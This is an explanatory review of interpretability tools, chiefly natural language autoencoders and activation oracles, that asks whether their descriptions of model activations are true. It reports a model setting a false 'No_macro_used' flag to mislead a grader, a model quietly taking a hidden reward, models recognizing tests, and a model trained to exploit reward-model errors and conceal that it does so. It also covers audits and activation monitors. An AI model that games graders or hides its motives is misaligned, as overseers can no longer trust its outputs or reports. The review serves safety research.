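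The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into each summary in a way that would be hard to remove. One summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end of training, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, but without praise.

These results are fairly reassuring because they suggest that training removes a bias unrelated to the text, but a bias that varies with the text might survive. For example, if the summaries had described every refusal as fear of punishment, that description would have helped the reconstructor recognize refusals, and training would have created little pressure to remove it.

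In the last experiment, the researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. However, its summaries still nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for claims that were partly true.

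| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the normal autoencoder, although more than 99% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions slightly more truthful but made the normal autoencoder's descriptions much less truthful, even as the normal autoencoder's FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

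The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words are enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Both versions usually quoted the last token correctly, so the researchers trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3 8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose descriptions quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the text on average. Much of a good reconstruction score may therefore require little more than the last few words.

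The other explanation is that the false claims are false in a consistent way. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn that those villages indicate such texts. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

The study used one small and fairly old model, and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic. Even its normal autoencoder wrote far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, although the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61). A larger model might do better after a false warm start. But in the comparison with Opus 4.6, the autoencoder with better reconstruction also made more false claims.

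### From a good reconstruction to a true description

Suppose that a verbalizer describes an activation as "the model deciding to soften bad news", and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation accurately. Someone who concludes that the description is true has to assume that:

1. the reconstructor used the ordinary meaning of the words, not a code;
2. it used this particular claim, not only the rest of the description;
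3. the claim wouldn't have helped if it had been false;
4. a claim that helps to identify an activation also says correctly what the activation does.

The first assumption has the strongest evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing or translating the descriptions caused a small loss of FVE, which didn't grow during training.

Two other rewrites, removing contradictions and condensing the description to two or three sentences, did lower FVE substantially. Both remove content, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably don't treat the loss as evidence of a code. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing contradictions makes reconstruction worse, the reconstructor was probably using some false claims.

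Denamganaï tested for private codes by substituting a reconstructor trained with a different verbalizer. This outside reconstructor hasn't learned any code the original pair shares, so it should recover less from the descriptions if they contain one. For the Qwen2.5 7B autoencoder, it did no worse than the original in a test of matching descriptions to accounts of the text. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better, which suggests that the verbalizer and its reconstructor had developed some private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also concludes that models can pass a reconstruction test by using private codes or by conveying only the gist.

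None of these tests would detect a verbalizer that called spiders "scorpions", and Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score could either. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed, such as exchanging "spider" and "scorpion" everywhere. If the verbalizer AV applies the rule to its descriptions and the reconstructor AR reverses it before reading them, then

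$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The rebuilt activations and every score based on them are exactly the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone reading them. The proof shows that a high FVE can't guarantee true descriptions. It doesn't show that training tends to produce such exchanges, and FVE and truth could still be correlated in practice.

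Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims the reconstructor uses by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

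Šekrst and Geld argue that the results are what one would expect if the reconstructor rewarded closeness to the text rather than truth. If it rewarded truth, a false claim on the right subject should be no more useful than one on the wrong subject. But naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still helps, because it moves the rebuilt activation towards Korean history, the correct subject. On this account, true claims do best because they are usually the closest to the text. If the reconstructor did penalize false claims, training should also have made them rarer, and it didn't.

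The last assumption matters most for anyone who wants to know what a model was thinking, but nobody has tested it this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that first lists apologetic words associated with the activation, such as "sorry", and then says the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The words alone might be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not make the reconstruction any worse.

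In reality, the replacement would probably shift the rebuilt activation a little, as Šekrst and Geld accept. They argue that the score would depend on the direction of the shift, not on whether the model was softening bad news.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader judge whether a particular claim is true. A language model wrote short, true accounts of real conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. Another language model had to pick the true account from up to nine, using the verbalizer's description of an activation from the end of the conversation.

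The false versions are all edits of the true one, so a judge may be able to spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from a different conversation. If $A$ is the average share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, and $A_0$ is the same share with the wrong description, the gain from the evidence is

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

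A gain of 0 means that the description didn't help, and 1 means that it made the judge perfect.

| What the judge received | Gain |
|---|---|
| Verbalizer's description, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% |
| Verbalizer's description, Gemma 3 12B | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma 3 12B | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens | at most 7% |
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |

The descriptions were much more useful when the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. For Qwen, the gains were between 58% and 74%, depending on how the accounts were compared. The judge could therefore usually identify the conversation from the descriptions, but they rarely helped it reject a false account of that conversation.

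The oracle might have done better under other conditions. Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text", although oracles are meant for specific questions, and used activations from a layer it hadn't trained on. The test is also difficult for verbalizers, because a description of two or three short passages may not mention the detail that distinguishes the accounts. But someone who relies on a description to decide whether a model is following or breaking a rule may need this kind of distinction.

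### Relying on themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic don't recommend taking individual claims at face value. They read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. They also point out that readers can check descriptions against the original text and catch obvious mistakes about it.

They tested the advice about repetition by describing the last ten tokens of each text. Claims from the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the earlier tokens' descriptions. The verbalizer is unlikely to invent the same random detail twice, so checking for repetition helps to filter out details like the white jacket. It helps less with systematic mistakes, because the same model writes all ten descriptions from similar activations. If the model had learned to describe every refusal as fear of punishment, that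 claim would appear in all of them.

Evidence also supports the advice about themes. Themes were right more than twice as often as details for Opus 4.6, and descriptions worked well for identifying conversations in Denamganaï's test. But roughly a third of the thematic claims were wrong. Themes are also right more often partly because they are less specific, since "a text about Korean history" is true of many more texts than "a text that mentions King Jungjong".

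Bazzani and Mossing tried to train verbalizers to be more accurate. They used a language model to reward true claims about the text and its likely continuation, and to penalize false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became less common, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language programme that gives its prize winners Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago. The verbalizer trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is right but not very informative.

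The researchers had more success using the reward only for the last 50 rounds. Accuracy improved substantially, while a rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations, but otherwise did about as well as before on their tests.

The reward in this kind of training ignores claims that can't be checked, including claims about the model's inner state. A verbalizer could therefore become very accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about what the model was thinking. Readers currently have reason to be careful with everything else in a description because verbalizers often make mistakes about the text. If those mistakes became rare, readers might trust the remaining claims more even though they had no better reason to.

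Šekrst and Geld make a related objection to reading for themes. Treating a theme as a hypothesis makes sense if there is another way to test it, but there may be no such test for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion. The reader would then have only the theme as evidence.

### Confident answers from activation oracles

Activation oracles also produce fabricated claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find harder to recognize. An oracle can build a wrong answer around the question it is asked, so the answer can sound relevant. In one test, the researchers asked an oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. Its answer was an unrelated explanation that people had supposedly chosen the brand name "C4YOURSELF" because it was easy to remember.

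Rewording a question could also raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10%. For example, the researchers compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a version that asked whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The reworded question suggests a motive, which may hint at the expected answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained some oracles on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text, and on one test these oracles did that instead of answering the question. All of these oracles were trained with a simple method and a single set of questions, so the errors may be less common in oracles with more varied training.

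### Whether verbalizations go beyond the input text

Even a true description might only repeat information from the input text, in which case anyone who has the text wouldn't need the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined whether verbalizations provide anything more in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it can be found inside a model but not by prompting the model and reading its answer.

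They first re-examined a standard test in which a verbalizer answers questions about activations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the question and the original text, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the copy was right 64% of the time, the same as a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions. With Ministral 8B, the copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Patchscopes, which requires no training, scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer's answers reveal anything about the model's computation.

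Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. When they used activations from every token, this method was about as accurate as the trained verbalizer on most kinds of questions. The verbalizer might be doing much the same thing internally.

To test whether the answers came from the model's knowledge or the verbalizer's, the researchers trained a model on biographies of invented people but did not train the verbalizer on them. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on the question of which country a person came from.

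| Method | Stereotypical | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 72% | 3% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer could have achieved its high accuracy in the first column by guessing the country from the name. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when guessing no longer worked. On activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned.

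Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned the facts about the made-up people and the model under study hadn't. The trained verbalizer gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from knowledge in the model under study.

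These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers from 2024. The later oracles from Karvonen and colleagues recovered some facts about fictional people, so a verbalizer can sometimes report what another model has learned, though not reliably.

Bazzani and Mossing report a more favourable result for autoencoders. They removed texts that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3 8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of a student writing in English. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations apparently contained information about the writers that it couldn't report when asked.

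Whether this goes beyond the text depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could find. The verbalizer had also learned to write from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Qwen, and might have picked up some of its skill at noticing such clues. The descriptions may be most useful when no stronger model is available to read the text, as is often the case for people studying the most capable models.

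Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions revealed if a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which no reader could determine from the text. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, so the activations contained this information. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them could recover little about its influence. Anyone who inferred from this omission that the hint had no effect would have been wrong whenever the hint had changed the answer.

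## Checking a claim about what a model was thinking

Denamganaï could check whether a hint had changed a model's answer by removing the hint and running the model again. Researchers can't check as directly whether a model suspected it was being tested, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they work out what else should be true if a description of the model's thinking is right, and look for that.

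Šekrst and Geld argue that a check on a description of what a model was thinking should be independent of that description. Their standard is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who swapped Texas features for California ones and found that the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas features had represented something else, the model probably wouldn't have answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks on their natural language autoencoders, and a false description could have passed some of them more easily than others.

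### Editing a description and steering with it

At the end of the line about the carrot, the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". This was plausible, because Lindsey and colleagues had found the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku considering "rabbit" at the same point in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it by changing the description and using the change to steer the model:

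1. They replaced everything in the description that had to do with the rhyme. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original description, $z$, and the edited one, $z'$, into activations.
3. The researchers subtracted the first activation from the second to get a direction, $\Delta$.
4. They added this direction to the model's own activation, $h$, at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

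The last two steps are

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where AR is the reconstructor and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and used "mouse" and "house" about equally often. Some completions partly broke down, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%.

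The result is weaker evidence for the description than it may seem. The reconstructor receives only text, so $\Delta$ depends on the two descriptions and not on the activation they are supposed to describe. Someone could write "a verse about a rabbit" and "a verse about a mouse" by hand and probably get a similar direction without reading any activation. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model, but it shows much less clearly that the verbalizer was right about the plan. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had been planning, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

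The formula also ignores the original size of $\Delta$. In the open version of *Natural Language Autoencoders* for Qwen2.5 7B, editing one claim often barely changes the rebuilt activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and detected an effect for only about 2% of them. The test was insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But if an edit has almost no effect on the reconstruction, $\Delta$ will be mostly noise, and the formula will still scale it up to full strength. The rabbit edit was less exposed to this problem because it changed many words with related meanings.

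A stricter version of the experiment replaces the model's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the right length. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. If either of the first two explanations is right, the verbalizer could have described a real plan, but the activation it read wasn't the only or main source of the rhyme.

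### From reward to penalty

A more serious case came up in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the script and meant the variable to mislead the grader. The model wrote none of these thoughts in its output.

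Anyone who reads the script can confirm that it contains a macro and a false statement about macros. Why the model added the variable is harder to establish. It may have done so to mislead a grader, or it may have learned that scripts with such flags tend to score well and added the variable without representing anyone it would mislead.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of awareness in a simpler setting with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number. The descriptions suggested that the model was aware of the reward, suspected it was being tested and was still considering both odd and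 even answers.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the resulting directions over five descriptions and steered the model at that token only. Odd answers were much more common than with a random steering vector, and every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't include the answer the researchers hoped for. The model had to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that came before the model's choice of number.

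Šekrst and Geld give a weaker reading. The direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalized. In that case, the state the researchers changed affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to steering in the same way.

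The model also gives odd numbers when it has no information about a reward. Steering might therefore have removed the reward from consideration without making the model represent a penalty. The random vector rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but it does not rule out this explanation. A setting in which a reward, a penalty and no information each led to a different answer would distinguish between a represented penalty and a missing reward.

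The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code greatly changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### A second tool and a wrong answer

Researchers can also check whether a different interpretability tool supports the same account. During testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was inaccurate or surprising. In one transcript, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, even though it had instructions to report results accurately.

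The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and its final answer drew on both the earlier result and the tool's output, but more heavily on the earlier result.

The behaviour alone shows that the model got 491 from somewhere other than the tool, but the model could have received 492, doubted it and recalculated. The verbalizer and the graph both indicate that it calculated 491 before it received 492. Their agreement is good evidence because the graph is built from sparse features and their estimated influence on the answer, without using the verbalizer. A confabulated account of an early calculation would be unlikely to match the graph by chance.

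The descriptions also mentioned deception, which the graph doesn't address. These mentions appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the conflict at that point rather than planning to deceive the user. This interpretation is sensible, but it rests on the verbalizer alone, and someone inclined to suspect the model could read the same mentions as an admission.

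Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features supported most of the claims in the descriptions, but that this agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For example, a feature for falsehood might be active both when a model detects an error and when it plans to lie.

### Replies in Russian

A claim about what a model was thinking can also suggest something about how it came to think that way. One example is the early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian, apparently because it thought the user was a native Russian speaker.

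Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five transcripts in which the model switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to the right language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not mentioning languages at random. The word "vodka" in the Russian prompt does not fully explain that case, because Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

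The cues seemed too weak to justify such a persistent assumption, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses untranslated, the model would have learned to guess the user's original language from small hints. The researchers searched for such data and found it.

This is a demanding check, because the data would probably not have existed if the hypothesis had been wrong, and the verbalizer's output could not have created them. It mainly supports the account of where the behaviour came from. Retraining the model without the faulty data would test that account more directly. The data are weaker evidence that the model had a belief about the user. A model trained on these examples might have learned only that certain English prompts precede Russian replies, and its activations would then contain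 "Russian" as a prediction about the next words. A verbalizer could easily misdescribe that prediction as a belief that the user is a native Russian speaker.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined transcripts in which Opus 4.6 calculated the right answer to a problem, 24, but kept writing 48 and seemed increasingly frustrated. Before using the autoencoder, they suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers. A description that fits an existing suspicion is weaker evidence than one that suggests something new, because readers can usually find some support for what they expect among four or five passages at each token.

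### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Developers test models in invented scenarios to find out how they would behave in real ones. One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it is given information that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. If the model detects that Kyle is fictional, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it would behave well in a real situation.

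In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and gave no sign of suspicion in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To test whether such descriptions were informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in ways that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

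The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and asked a language model whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

**Evaluation and deployment.** The first comparison was between 16 evaluations and real use. Anthropic and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report these figures:

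| Transcripts of Opus 4.6 | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Tests for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never voiced suspicion in the tests for destructive actions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% for Claude Code as an approximate noise floor, although both transcripts behind that figure were conversations about designing evaluations. Readings were above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model said nothing about a test in any transcript.

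With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. The reading for SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, but a reading just above 5% might not reflect any awareness.

The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations at every layer. They calculated the vector by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them, even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model never mentioned a test. In older data from nine safety evaluations, readings on six started near zero, and readings on the other three fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the vector.

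Finally, Claude rewrote the user prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rewritten prompts gave the same or lower readings on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

### Suspicion or recognition

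All three manipulations had the expected effect, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from this that the autoencoder can detect suspicions the model doesn't express. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but they argue that none of the manipulations shows this state is a belief. An activation that represented artificial prompts, or the formatting of benchmarks, would produce the same pattern of readings.

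The rewritten chemistry question sounds more realistic, but it also lacks the lettered options of an exam question. If the readings fell, it could be because the model was less suspicious of being tested or because it no longer recognized the exam format. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". A model might recognize that format without concluding anything about why it had received the task.

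The steering experiment gives little information about what the model believes when nobody is steering it. The vector comes from a prompt about testing, and the researchers add it at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The experiment therefore puts the idea of a test into the activation and confirms that the verbalizer can find it there. This is a useful check on the verbalizer, which might have ignored the idea or mentioned it everywhere.

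The suspicion could also come from the verbalizer rather than from the model it describes, like some of the answers that Li and colleagues examined. If an activation contained only "a bug report in a standard format", a verbalizer trained from a capable model could infer that the task came from a benchmark. Its readings would then vary with the format, just as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed.

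Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer to this. The verbalizer receives one activation, not the whole transcript, so they expect it to have less opportunity to combine clues. They also prefer it to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, because the model could then notice clues it had missed the first time, and a deceptive model could lie. These are good reasons to use activations, but not necessarily to use a verbalizer, since, as they say, simple probes might pass the same three checks.

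The percentages are also easy to misread. If each description had an independent chance $q$ of referring to a test, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

A reading of 26% would then need a $q$ of only 0.6%, or about one description in 170. The same $q$ would give a reading of 6% with ten tokens per transcript instead of 50, and 70% with 200 tokens. Real descriptions from the same transcript aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why 26% can't mean the model was 26% sure, or even that it was suspicious in 26% of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice of 50 tokens arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

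The readings can fail even as comparisons. In the blackmail test, they indicated awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own words. One reason is that the model writes thousands of tokens and may mention its suspicion in only a few of them, so a sample can miss it. But if the relevant passage took up 100 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 would still include at least one of them 64% of the time. More worryingly, the verbalizer's descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it either, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model has no suspicions.

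### A model with a planted motive

None of these checks compares a description with a known answer, but researchers can come closer to doing so by giving a model a hidden motive and seeing whether an auditor finds it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. The model first learned about 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents about an Oxford study. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

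Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found a description that connected this to "known reward model biases". SAEs had features for some of the individual habits but not for the idea that linked them.

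This is the strongest evidence that descriptions can be useful, since the researchers knew the right answer and counted the failures, which made up at least 85% of the attempts. Several details make the result harder to generalize:

- The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. One trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific habits but never the reward model. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
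- The researchers extended an older grading rule so that an auditor could succeed by citing evidence from inside the model. This was fair, because the old rule gave such evidence too little credit, but it also made a description that named the motive enough for a win.
- Auditors that could search the early training data found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.
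- The autoencoder helped auditors connect the habits to a motive but did not help them find significantly more habits.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the modified model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, even though the autoencoder's own training data never mentioned it. When it received an activation from a chocolate recipe, it might have supplied the connection to reward models itself. That wouldn't matter in an audit meant to find out what the model had learned, because the copy had learned the same things. But in that case the result wouldn't show that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

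### The cases that nobody publishes

The evaluation-awareness readings and the auditing test cover all the transcripts or attempts in a planned comparison. The stories about the rhyme, the tool and the Russian replies are examples that researchers chose, many of them from audits in which a description had pointed to something interesting. Lindsey and colleagues gave a success rate for their attribution graphs, but the case studies have no comparable figure, so a reader can't tell how often descriptions lead to a discovery.

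This matters because a long transcript produces thousands of claims. An investigator who follows up the most promising ones will sometimes find support for a claim by chance, and the successful investigations are the ones that make good examples. The faulty training data are still real, whatever happened in other investigations. But the case studies can't show how much to trust a new description before anyone has checked it.

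Some information may also never appear in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. They don't know how common such cases are.

### From audits to monitors

When Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, it recommended using other means to confirm what the descriptions suggested before fully trusting it, and considered the autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December the company's interpretability team was spending more of its time on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude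 models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's chain of thought may reveal less than it used to.

The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. An investigator working on a single incident has time to steer the model, draw an attribution graph or search the training data. A monitor that watches a model in use has to raise an alarm before anyone has run these checks. Even so, Lindsey argues that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly.

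## Assistants that narrate the output of other tools

Drawing an attribution graph or reading a lens usually involves writing code and then working out what the result means. Some assistants now do both when a user types a question into a chat window. The assistant's language model writes its narrative from a tool's output and never receives activations. Errors in a narrative should be easier to find than errors in a verbalization, because a reader can compare the narrative with the output it was based on.

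### The parts of a chat assistant

Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, describe an assistant for people who want to inspect a language model without writing code. It answers a question in four steps:

1. An orchestrator, Gemma 3 27B, turns the question into a task and fills in anything the user left out.
2. A router compares the task with a description of each module and picks the module whose description is closest in meaning.
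3. The module runs its tool. One module maps attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others. Another analyses individual layers and attention heads, a third tests for toxic or biased text, and a fourth searches research papers.
4. The orchestrator explains the result in prose.

An error at any step can pass through the later ones unnoticed. In one example, the user asks how the model attends to other tokens when it processes the word "she", but doesn't supply a sentence. The orchestrator makes one up: "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." Maria is the only person in it, so even an accurate attention map wouldn't help a user who wanted to know how the model would choose between two women.

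The router could also pick the wrong module. Two modules deal with attention, and Prasai and colleagues say that choosing between overlapping tasks needs improvement.

In the other example, the user asks whether the model shows gender bias when it answers questions. The assistant has the model continue sentence openings from a collection called BOLD and measures how favourably it writes about different groups. The scores might be correct, but they measure how the model continues sentences, and a summary could easily present them as a finding about how it answers questions.

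The summary can add errors of its own. An attention map shows which tokens a model draws on, but not whether they affect its output. If the orchestrator wrote that the model "understands that 'she' is Maria", it would be claiming more than the map shows. Readers could also mistake a general finding about attention heads, returned by the module that searches research papers, for a finding about the user's model.

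If each of the four steps were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole answer would be right 81% of the time. The real figure is unknown because Prasai and colleagues demonstrate the assistant on these two examples but don't test whether its summaries are accurate.

### Making a story out of tokens

A lens readout is harder to narrate than an attention map because many of its tokens don't appear in the text, and the narrator has to decide which ones matter and how they fit together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the Jacobian lens treats a model's concepts as a flat collection. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could refer to one spider with eight legs or to eight spiders.

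Single tokens are easy to misread too. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After the first few words, nearly all 80 ranked in the readout's top 25 in at least one layer, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The researchers think the model was representing the category as a whole. A narrator could accurately report that "zebra" appeared in such a readout but wrongly conclude that the model was thinking about zebras in particular.

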